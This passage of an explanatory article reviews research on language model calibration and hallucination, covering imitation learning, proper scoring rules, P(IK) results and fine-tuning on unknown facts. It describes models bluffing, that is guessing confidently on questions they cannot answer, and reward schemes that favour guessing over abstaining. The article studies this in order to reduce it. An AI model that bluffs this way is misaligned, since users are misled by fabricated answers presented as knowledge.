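Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert they imitated picked the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. When the model treated its own choices as if they were the expert's, two of three runs settled mostly on a wrong machine. This happened because the model counted each choice as 6-to-1 evidence that the chosen machine was the best, but a failure to pay out as only 3-to-1 evidence against. Picking a machine and losing therefore still doubled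 the odds the model gave to that machine being the best. When the model treated its choices as interventions, all three runs moved to the best machine. Three runs only illustrate the effect, and the paper contains no experiment on a trained language model.

The analysis also shows that guessing $h$ and acting on the guess is reasonable if the model sees the results of its actions and doesn't treat the actions themselves as evidence about $h$. This is Thompson sampling, a standard method for learning by trial and error. A chatbot often never learns whether its answer to a factual question was right, so it lacks the feedback to correct its guess.

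To fix this, Ortega and colleagues let the model act, ask the expert what they would have done at that point, and apply the loss to the expert's answer. This requires the expert to be available throughout training. Recorded demonstrations are not enough in general, however many there are, because they do not show what the expert knew. Most pretraining text consists of such records.

### Difficulty that people and models share

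The 100-question example is probably too pessimistic because it assumes that the demonstrator's gaps are unrelated to the model's. Obscure subjects are hard for people and also appear rarely in the text a model learns from, so the demonstrator should say "I don't know" more often on questions similar to those the model can't answer.

Suppose all 10 of the demonstrator's gaps fall among the model's 40. When the system draws its replies at random, the model answers the 60 questions it knows, declines 10 of the others, and guesses at the remaining 30, getting 7.5 right and 22.5 wrong on average. It now declines only questions it doesn't know, but it still declines 10 instead of 40 because the number of abstentions is set by the demonstrator's gaps.

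The problem disappears if the system outputs the most likely reply. On those 40 questions, "I don't know" has a probability of 0.25 and each of the four candidate answers about 0.19, so the model declines all 40. It gets the other 60 right. If a model and the person it copies tend to find the same questions hard, that is therefore a serious objection to any claim that an imitator must bluff. The objection is stronger the more closely the gaps in their knowledge match. Schulman granted that models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer to a simple question.

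The match between the person's knowledge and the model's is likely to be worst for things that are obvious to the person but unavailable to the model, such as what is on the desk, what happened last week, or what the other speaker meant. People seldom write that they don't know these things, because they do. The post's common-sense example is one such case, and research on dialogue gives some evidence about when people ask about such things.

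### What the context reveals

If the text before a reply contains everything the demonstrator knew, there is no $h$ left to average over. According to the post, this would work in principle but is impractical, because so much in an ordinary exchange goes unsaid and the model's reply doesn't reveal when a developer has left something out. Ortega and colleagues are more optimistic and expect the effect to be negligible in many domains, where the observations contain enough information about the task and the expert's intentions.

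Robert and Qader take a test from robotics. Giving the teacher extra information is safe if the student can infer that information from what it perceives, but harmful if the student has to assume it. They cite a self-driving system in which one program was given the exact layout of the scene and learned to drive, and a second program with only a camera learned by copying the first. This worked because the layout is visible in the camera image. By the same test, it is safe to train a model to copy summaries of documents it is also given, but not to copy answers the teacher gave from memory.

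The test does not settle the calculator case. *ViCuR* (2026), which trains models on images, proves that a teacher's hint creates no information gap if the image fully determines the hint, but adds that the student must still learn to find the relevant detail in the image. A student that cannot find it is like the poor calculator, because it has all the information but cannot use it.

Context can also indicate who is speaking. A base model that continues a beginner's forum post will produce more admissions of ignorance than one that continues an encyclopedia article. But those admissions reflect the limits of the beginner's knowledge, which may differ from the model's.

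### Correction by rewards

Reinforcement learning is the proposed remedy in all three versions of the argument. According to the post, overconfident and underconfident agents both earn less reward, so rewards push a model towards calibration. Schulman argued that imitation can teach a model how to express doubt, challenge a premise or admit a mistake, and that rewards can teach it when to do so.

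Whether this works depends on the scoring. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, then guessing on one of the 40 questions that the model has a 25% chance of getting right is worth 0.25 points on average. Abstaining is worth 0, so the reward favours bluffing. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing is worth $-0.5$ on average and abstaining is better. Goldberg proposes a high score for right answers, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for errors, but warns that these scores are hard to balance. According to The Decoder, Schulman said that OpenAI's reward model at the time predicted which of two answers people would prefer, but not how much better or more correct it was. The human raters also could not always check the facts.

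Imitation can also leave a model with faults that rewards do not correct. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already produces occasionally, but Goldberg points out that a model may never say "I don't know", so he suggests teaching the phrase by imitation first. In the four-door task, a student that has copied the teacher has to unlearn its habit and then find the code for door 1 by chance, which is practically impossible if the code is long. In Weihs and colleagues' experiments on this task, imitation alone averaged a reward of $-0.59$, and combinations of imitation and rewards averaged $-0.17$. Their own method used imitation only where a student could reproduce the teacher's choice and relied on rewards elsewhere. It scored 1, the highest expected reward for a student without the teacher's knowledge.

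## The argument that predicting text well already requires calibration

The argument for imitation, like the argument against it, starts from log loss. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so probabilities that are too high or too low increase a model's loss on average. If a simple adjustment to the model's confidences would lower the loss, further training should make that adjustment. According to this argument, a well-trained base model becomes calibrated even though nobody trained it to report its confidence.

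### Why training should remove simple errors of confidence

Model C in the earlier comparison always gives a confidence of 95% and is right 70% of the time. Under log loss, its average penalty is $-0.7\ln 0.95 - 0.3\ln 0.05 \approx 0.93$. Replacing every 95% with 70% cuts the penalty to 0.61. This correction requires only a rule for converting one confidence into another, and no new knowledge about the questions.

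The general result comes from Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a model reports, $y$ the outcome, and $\kappa$ any rule that converts reported probabilities into other probabilities. For every strictly proper loss $\ell$, the model is perfectly calibrated exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x))] \leq \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))] \quad \text{for every } \kappa$$

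The proof relies on the loss being proper. If events that the model rates at 70% happen 70% of the time, no other number scores better for them. If they happen 60% of the time, changing 70% to 60% lowers the loss. The condition is much weaker than being the best possible predictor. Model A meets it by assigning 70% to every answer, although this doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which the calibration error is small if and only if smooth adjustments can barely lower the loss.

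A low loss alone does not guarantee calibration, because some kinds of model cannot make the necessary adjustment. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, a simple method that fits an S-shaped curve. Half the data points belong to class 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half belong to class 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is 0 below −1, ½ between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. An S-shaped curve cannot follow those steps, and the curve with the lowest loss is badly miscalibrated. Always predicting 50% would be calibrated but have a higher loss.

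Neural networks are more flexible, since a few extra layers can make most simple adjustments. But the adjustment has to lower the loss on new data as well as on the training data. Older image classifiers were trained repeatedly on small datasets until they fitted them almost perfectly, which made them overconfident on new images. Many large language models are trained on each piece of text only once, so their training loss stays close to their loss on unseen text. Nakkiran and colleagues add that language model developers monitor the loss on unseen text and stop training before it rises, while developers of image classifiers often continue training as long as the error rate falls.

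### Early tests on multiple-choice questions and self-evaluation

The best-known early evidence is from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested its base models, which had between 0.8 and 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Calibration improved with size and when the prompt contained a few solved examples.

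Accuracy and calibration depended heavily on the question format. Both fell when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the 52-billion-parameter model chose too rarely. That option requires a model to judge whether each of the other answers is right, whereas ordinary multiple choice only requires it to compare them.

In their next test, the model had to make that judgement directly. It wrote an answer, then was shown the question and its answer and had to choose between "True" and "False". P(True) is the probability it gave to "True". Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the model rated above 50% were right much more often than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also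 helped, though less for code and mathematical word problems than for short answers.

P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a prediction that a model makes from the question alone, before it has proposed an answer. Base models do not produce this number, so Kadavath and colleagues trained them to. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, checked them, and fine-tuned the model to predict the share that was right. They then tested the 52-billion-parameter version on other tasks:

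| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

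The four training tasks were the first four in the table, so the word problems were new to both versions. Discrimination carried over from trivia better than calibration did. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained model ranked questions very well, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the model whose training included arithmetic. On missing words, it gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every question 50%.

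P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, even though the training questions came without any. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho hall before the question.

A model could do well at P(IK) just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models that had learned from different text. On the 650 trivia questions that only the first model got right, its average P(IK) was 0.463, against 0.409 for the second. On the 826 that only the second got right, the first averaged 0.408 and the second 0.477. Each model's average was higher on the questions that it alone got right, but by only about 6 percentage points. P(IK) seems to have mostly reflected how hard the questions were for both models.

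Multiple-choice calibration and P(True) support the argument more strongly than P(IK) does, because the researchers measured them in base models without further training, so they show what imitation had already produced. P(IK) shows that the information was available, but the researchers had to train the model on its own record of right and wrong answers to extract it. Kadavath and colleagues also note that their tests don't distinguish the truth from what people say is true.

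### From single tokens to whole answers

In a multiple-choice test, the whole answer is one token, but good token probabilities may mean much less when a model writes freely. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of old models that predicted each word from the previous two. They were naturally calibrated on single words but wrote mostly gibberish. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes next-token calibration from semantic calibration, which concerns the meaning of whole answers.

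Nothing in the training loss mentions the meaning of an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues explain in four steps why calibration could reach that level anyway:

1. Grouping sampled replies by meaning turns the language model into a classifier that predicts the most common meaning, with the semantic confidence as its probability.
2. Suppose this prediction is right only 60% of the time on questions where the semantic confidence is 70%. Making every wording of the favoured answer slightly less likely, so that their combined share drops to 60%, would lower the log loss by about 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's semantic confidence is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type lowers its loss.
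3. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to spread the adjustment over its next-token probabilities. To do this, it needs to know how likely each possible token is to lead to the favoured answer.
4. It also needs to know its overall confidence before the first token, because the size of the adjustment depends on it. The theory therefore predicts calibration when a model can easily predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing.

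The third step has a simple form. Let $g$ be the chance that a reply continuing with a given token will end in the favoured answer. The adjusted probability of that token is

$$p'(\text{token}) \propto p(\text{token})\,\bigl[1 + (c-1)\,g\bigr]$$

where $c$ sets the size of the adjustment. Going from 70% to 60% requires $c \approx 0.64$. If the favoured answer is Canberra, a token that commits the reply to Canberra has $g = 1$, and its probability is multiplied by 0.64. A token that commits it to Sydney has $g = 0$ and keeps its weight. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, Canberra's share is 60%.

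The model can do all of this by predicting what it would itself say, without knowing which answer is correct. That prediction is easy for a question like the capital of Australia but often impossible for a long calculation, because the model has no answer until it has done the working.

There are proofs of the equivalence in the second step and of the claim that the adjustment is simple to represent once the model has $g$. But the argument also assumes, without proof, that pretraining finds every adjustment that is easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues consider this plausible and have proved a weaker statement that supports it. They therefore tested three predictions: base models that answer directly should be calibrated, preference tuning or reinforcement learning can break calibration, and step-by-step reasoning can also break it.

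### More than 650 evaluations

The tests covered base and chat versions of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four collections: school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and short factual questions chosen to be difficult for earlier GPT models (SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five examples that showed the model whether to reply with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers used up to 10,000 questions from each collection and drew 50 replies to each question directly from the model's probabilities. This gave more than 650 evaluations.

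Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. Replying in a word or a sentence made little difference, as the theory predicts, since both styles convey the same answer. Even models with less than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and calibration had no visible relation to accuracy. A weak base model gets many SimpleQA questions wrong, but its answers also scatter about as much as its accuracy warrants. In the multiple-choice results of Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, larger models were better calibrated.

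Many of the chat models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Because chat models go through several kinds of training, the paper also compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by preference tuning. The preference-tuned version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This result fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning uses the same log loss as pretraining. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and the result may not hold when the fine-tuning examples contain facts the model lacks.

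Other researchers had seen calibration worsen after reward-based training. Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI's 2023 curves for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities from chat models trained on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated, but flattening them all by the same amount largely fixed the problem on three tests. Chat training may also change how a model judges its own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user.

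Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. If 30 of 50 solutions end in 42 and the other 20 end in various wrong numbers, the semantic confidence is 60%. On the easier school problems, however, the most common answer was almost always right. The same base models were calibrated when they had to answer the same kinds of problem immediately, so mathematics itself was not the cause. Chat models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the harder ones.

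Nakkiran and colleagues then tested the condition behind their theory more directly. They added a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to base models and trained it to produce each model's usual final answers immediately, in the same proportions. The training data contained only the model's own answers, right or wrong. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 in all three reply styles on the school mathematics problems. Models tended to be well calibrated where the adapter could closely match their spread of answers.

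The comparison has only 15 data points, and the ones with high error were the step-by-step cases and the smallest model writing full sentences. It therefore mostly shows a difference between step-by-step reasoning and direct answering, which the other experiments had already found. The smallest model's result is more informative because that model failed both tests without reasoning step by step.

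The theory covers only familiar kinds of question, and Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, a collection built around common human misconceptions. (Kadavath and colleagues did find large models calibrated on TruthfulQA, but with lettered options to choose from.)

### Other forms of pretraining

Some language models, called masked models, learn by filling in blanks instead of predicting the next token. Kissling and colleagues compared eight masked models with 17 next-token models by checking which of several statements about a fact each model gave the highest probability. With one wording per fact, calibration errors ranged from 0.08 to 0.40 for the next-token models and from 0.40 to 0.59 for the masked ones. Averaging over five wordings reduced the ranges to 0.02 to 0.13 for next-token models and 0.12 to 0.27 for masked ones.

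The masked models were smaller, with at most 561 million parameters, while the next-token models had as many as 12 billion. But size does not explain the whole gap, since the next-token model OPT-350M had an error of 0.27, lower than that of any masked model. A plausible reason is that a masked model learns the probability of one missing word at a time. Multiplying those probabilities does not give a true probability for the whole statement, so training does not directly correct a confidence score calculated that way. The next-token models' good results also depend on how researchers measure confidence, since these models were mostly overconfident when tested with a single wording.

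### Why a calibrated base model still produces falsehoods

A base model can be calibrated and still make things up. Kalai and Vempala proved that calibration guarantees this for arbitrary facts, meaning those that no rule can predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday.

Suppose the training data contains a million statements of this type, all true, and 400,000 of them give a fact that appears nowhere else in the data. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 40% chance that its fact is missing from the rest. By the same reasoning, about 40% of new statements by the same people will give facts that are not in the training data. This is the Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool in statistics.

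To match the way people write, a calibrated model has to give about 40% of its probability to statements it has never seen. Unseen false statements vastly outnumber unseen true ones, and the model has no means of telling them apart. Almost all of the 40% therefore goes to falsehoods. If the share of facts seen only once is $\widehat{MF}$ and the number of training statements is $n$, the simplest form of the bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

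$$\text{Hallucination rate} \geq \widehat{MF} - \text{Miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{Facts}|}{|\text{Possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms come to 0.0003 and 0.007. A perfectly calibrated model would then produce falsehoods at least 39% of the time when it writes statements of this type.

The bound applies only to facts that are both arbitrary and rare. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent book titles or journal references, since these usually appear many times in the training data. They also find no statistical reason for mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules. When base models make these errors, there is another cause, such as a model being too small to store every title. The proof also assumes that no unseen statement is much more probable than the others.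 *Innovation* (2026) shows that without a further regularity assumption, the error term grows with the size of the training set until the bound no longer rules anything out.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before. They trained the models on 10,000 statements that each named an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. The increase was less than one for one, which the bound allows because miscalibration also rose. They also fine-tuned larger language models on short biographies and deliberately miscalibrated them by repeating as little as 5% of the examples. This cut falsehoods by up to 40% without reducing accuracy,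 and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups.

### The 2025 version, with questions and "I don't know"

The original theorem covers a model that writes statements without a prompt and never abstains. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends it to questions and to replies such as "I don't know". The paper compares writing a true statement with the apparently easier task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. In this second task, half the statements are real examples from the training distribution and half are random errors. The language model counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors.

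Write $|V|$ for the number of valid statements and $\delta$ for the difference between how often the model produces accepted statements and how often they occur in real text. Then

$$\text{Error rate} \geq 2 \times \text{(misjudgement rate)} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The model can misjudge a statement by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid statement. Each error it accepts has a probability above the cut-off of $1/|E|$, so the share of errors accepted can't exceed the probability that the model writes one of them. The valid statements it rejects are the part of real text below the cut-off. If $\delta$ is small, the model writes statements below the cut-off about as often as people do. The model writes valid statements from below the cut-off with a total probability of at most $|V|/|E|$, and the rest of what it writes there is wrong. Adding the two parts gives the inequality, with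 a factor of 2 because each type of statement makes up half the test.

If the model writes accepted statements too often or too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by the same constant, then rescaling the whole distribution to sum to one, would lower the log loss. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the rate at which the loss changes under this adjustment, so it is zero wherever training has reached a local minimum and the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala (2025) describes this as a weak type of calibration. It concerns a single cut-off, whereas expected calibration error covers all levels of confidence.

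For arbitrary facts, they again get a bound based on how many appear only once. Suppose the questions are about birthdays, so that each has 364 wrong answers, and 20% of the training examples are birthdays that appear once. If there are $N$ training examples and $\delta$ is zero, then with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{Error rate} \geq 0.20 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

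With 100 million examples, the model gets at least 18% of its replies wrong. With one million, the lower bound is only about 8%, because the last term is larger. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that would be wrong at most about 20.1% of the time with 100 million examples, so for large training sets the bound is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

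### Calibrated about the text, unreliable in a single reply

Kalai and colleagues conclude that a language model that makes no errors of this type must be uncalibrated. They describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Its answers are always right, so it could state 100% confidence in each and be perfectly calibrated about its own accuracy. It is uncalibrated only as a predictor of text, because people answer many of the questions it declines. If a model said "I don't know" to every birthday question, its $\delta$ would equal the share of those questions that people answer in the training text.

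The same distinction removes the apparent conflict with the argument about averaging over what the demonstrator knows. In the 100-question example, the imitator's probabilities are perfectly calibrated as predictions of what the demonstrator will say, but slightly underconfident as estimates of what is true. It assigns its favoured answers a probability of 90% on the questions it knows, where they are always right, and 22.5% on the others, where they are right 25% of the time. Its confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.93, yet it still guesses at most of the questions it doesn't know.

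Both arguments are therefore correct about the same model, but a user usually sees only one reply. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each date alone looks like a remembered fact, and only comparing them shows that the model was guessing.

The wording of a reply need not reveal the model's uncertainty, because a base model copies phrases such as "I'm certain" from people who were describing their own knowledge. Nakkiran and colleagues do not address stated confidence in their theory or experiments. The P(True) results suggest that a model can put its uncertainty into words when it has examples to follow. Its verdicts were fairly well calibrated when the prompt included 20 answers with correct verdicts, but not without those examples.

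A developer can also use the probabilities without relying on the model's words. In the 100-question example, a system could sample many answers to each question and decline whenever the most common one makes up less than 50% of the samples. It would answer the 60 questions the model knows and decline the other 40. This method takes more computation per question, and it works less well on a chat model whose later training has made its wrong answers more consistent.

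## What happens when example answers go beyond what the model knows

Goldberg claims that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to make things up when the example answers are ones the model never learned. To test this, researchers first have to find out which facts the model already knows. They also have to decide what to look for after fine-tuning, because "hallucination" can refer to two different faults. The model may be forgetting, if it gets a question wrong that it used to get right, or bluffing, if it never knew the answer and should have declined to give one.

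### Sorting facts by repeated questioning

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked a base model each factual question many times, showing it a different handful of solved examples first each time. They then sorted each fact into one of four groups by how consistently the model got it right. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, used the same method on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They asked it 3,530 questions drawn from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in, with 20 different prompts for each question.

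| Group | How the model answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Its likeliest answer is right with every prompt | 46.6% |
| MaybeKnown | Its likeliest answer is right with some prompts | 32.4% |
| WeaklyKnown | Its likeliest answer is never right, but a randomly drawn one sometimes is | 5.3% |
| Unknown | It never gives the right answer | 15.8% |

The label "unknown" is an estimate, since a model may have learned a fact and still fail to produce it in a limited number of attempts. The labels also apply only to the model tested, so another model would need its own labels.

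Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown ones much more slowly. As it learned them, it made more mistakes about facts it had already known, roughly in proportion to the number of unknown examples it had learned. Accuracy also fell on types of questions that were missing from the fine-tuning data. Relabelling the unknown examples with "I don't know" prevented the decline.

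Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the main result by fine-tuning a model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and testing it on other HighlyKnown facts. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format and got 93% of the test questions right. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and its accuracy fell to 78%. A copy trained only on known facts stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended at 85 to 86%, compared with 95 to 97% when trained without the unknown facts.

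Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less firmly, dropping from about 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown facts. But leaving out everything unfamiliar also lowered accuracy. After training on HighlyKnown facts alone, the model got about 5% of WeaklyKnown facts right, compared with about 14% after training on the mixture.

One of Goldberg's readers objected that fine-tuning all of a model's weights can store the new fact. These results support the objection, since the small Qwen model eventually answered about 95% of the unknown examples correctly, although it lost some of its older knowledge in the process.

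### Why a test of known facts cannot detect bluffing

Suppose again that a model knows 60 of 100 answers, and that before fine-tuning it declines to answer the other 40 questions. Fine-tuning might make it forget 15% of what it knew, or make it guess on those 40 questions, with a one-in-four chance of being right each time.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
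| Before fine-tuning | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| After forgetting | 51 | 9 | 40 | 42 |
| After learning to bluff | 70 | 30 | 0 | 40 |

Forgetting and bluffing do about equal harm here, but a test on the 60 known facts would detect only the forgetting. Plain accuracy on all 100 questions would even rise when the model learned to bluff.

The experiments on known and unknown facts measured forgetting, because Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Schulman and Goldberg were mainly worried about bluffing, where a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Their argument doesn't imply that learning to guess about unfamiliar places would make a model forget where Milan is. Testing their argument requires looking at questions the model cannot answer.

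### What the model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at exactly those questions. Their explanation begins with what a model can learn from an example it has no knowledge about. It cannot easily connect the question with the answer, but it can still lower its loss by learning what replies to unfamiliar questions usually look like. The best reply distribution that ignores the question is

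$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}\bigl(P(y), s_i\bigr)$$

where $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, $P_{\text{unf}}$ is simply the share of each reply among the unfamiliar examples. This is the averaging result from the argument against imitation, applied to the part of the data that the model does not know. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this distribution whenever it met an unfamiliar question after training.

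A test of this prediction used Llama 2 7B and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. In one training set, the right answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In another, the answers to familiar questions were spread the same way, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both resulting models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards giving each letter an equal chance, while the second moved towards an even split between B and C, a preference that the test questions themselves could not have produced.

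They then prepared three versions of a set of trivia questions:

| Label on familiar examples | Label on unfamiliar examples | Replies to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Correct answer | Mostly wrong answers |
| Correct answer | "I don't know" | Mostly "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" on a random subset, correct answer on the rest | The same random labelling | A mixture of answers and "I don't know" |

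The last two versions contained the same number of "I don't know" labels, but only the model whose labels matched its own gaps abstained more as questions became less familiar. With random labels, the model abstained about equally often regardless of what it knew. The random-label case closely resembles the earlier 100-question example, in which the demonstrator's gaps were unrelated to the model's. A model can learn the phrase "I don't know" from any demonstrator, but it learns when to use the phrase only if the demonstrations match its own knowledge.

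The pattern also held in a version of the trivia experiment on Mistral 7B, another base model. But the evidence has limits. Kang and colleagues counted a trivia question as unfamiliar if more than 6 of 12 sampled answers were wrong, and an MMLU question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the right letter less than about 70% probability. So the models partly knew many of the "unfamiliar" examples, and the theory barely covers partial knowledge. Each model was also trained for one narrow task, whereas a chatbot learns from many kinds of request at once.

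A more basic limit on the experiment as evidence for Goldberg's claim is that it does not show that training on correct answers created the model's habit of guessing. Unfamiliar questions were defined as those the base model tended to get wrong when prompted with a few solved examples, so the model was already guessing before fine-tuning. Training on correct answers may have preserved or strengthened that habit. The experiments do establish that the unfamiliar examples determine the form of the model's fallback reply, which can be a guess or an admission that it doesn't know.

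Reinforcement learning produced the same kind of fallback. In one set of trials, a right answer earned 2 points, while a wrong answer or an abstention lost 3. Guessing could never do worse than abstaining, and models guessed at unfamiliar questions. In another set, abstaining scored 0. If a model's chance of being right is $p$, a guess scores $2p - 3(1-p)$ on average, so guessing beats abstaining only when $p$ is above 60%. These models abstained more as questions became less familiar. As Goldberg had suggested, supervised fine-tuning had first taught them to say "I don't know", in this case 40% of the time on trivia questions.

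A model that scores other models' answers can also learn to rate unfamiliar answers as correct, whether or not they are, if all the unfamiliar answers in its training set are correct. Kang and colleagues avoided this by training the scoring model on answers from its own base model, which are usually wrong where its knowledge runs out. They then used this more cautious scoring model to train models that write biographies and plot summaries. The share of true facts in the biographies was 47% after supervised fine-tuning alone, 53% with an ordinary scoring model and 64% with the cautious one. For plot summaries, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. The models trained with the cautious scoring model gave less detail about obscure subjects, which let them respect the limits of their knowledge without saying "I don't know".

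### Three explanations for forgetting

Kang's experiments explain what a model says when it has no answer, but they do not explain why it should lose answers it had. Kaplan and colleagues compare three possible reasons:

- Copied behaviour: every fine-tuning example contains an answer, so the model learns to answer regardless of what it knows. Any unknown facts should then do similar damage.
- Limited capacity: new facts push out old ones as the model runs out of room. Damage should be widespread and grow with the number of new facts.
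- Interference: learning about one thing alters what the model stores about similar things. Damage should depend on how similar the new and old facts are.

To separate these, they taught the small Qwen model made-up facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The countries were real, and the questions and training procedure were the same for both kinds of name. The number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million.

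The model learned all the new facts in every case. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 percentage points from its peak. With identifiers, accuracy fell by only 0 to 4 points at every scale. Training on a million unknown facts could therefore leave old knowledge almost intact. This result would not be expected if the loss came from copied behaviour or simply from a lack of capacity.

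Name-like places might differ from identifiers in some way other than their similarity to real cities, so the researchers also made two intermediate kinds by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of an identifier. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal representation of each kind resembled its representation of real cities, on a scale where 1 means identical. They then taught the model 10,000 facts about each kind of place.

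| Kind of place name | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Loss of accuracy on known places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Invented name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Invented name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Invented name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Forgetting rose steadily with similarity, as the interference explanation predicts. Changing the answers had far less effect. When the researchers replaced the real countries with invented or random ones, a million name-like places still caused a drop of 38 to 41 points, while a million identifiers caused a drop of about 4.

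The answers may still have an effect of their own. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier finding that once a model has learned new facts, it becomes more likely to produce those answers even in irrelevant contexts. The paper also notes that most earlier studies mixed different types of knowledge during training, which makes the source of the errors harder to trace. Kaplan's made-up facts avoid that problem because they are all of one type, but for the same reason they do not explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw damage spread to other types of question.

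### How similar facts interfere

Kaplan and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical account of the interference. Suppose a model stores facts in a grid of numbers $W$ that links a pattern $k_x$ for each subject $x$ to a direction $u_y$ for each possible answer $y$. The score for answer $y$ is

$$s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

and the model gives the answer with the highest score. Now train it for one step on a new place $j$ in country $a$. The score for country $y$ on an old place $h$ changes by

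$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \times \langle k_j,\, k_h\rangle$$

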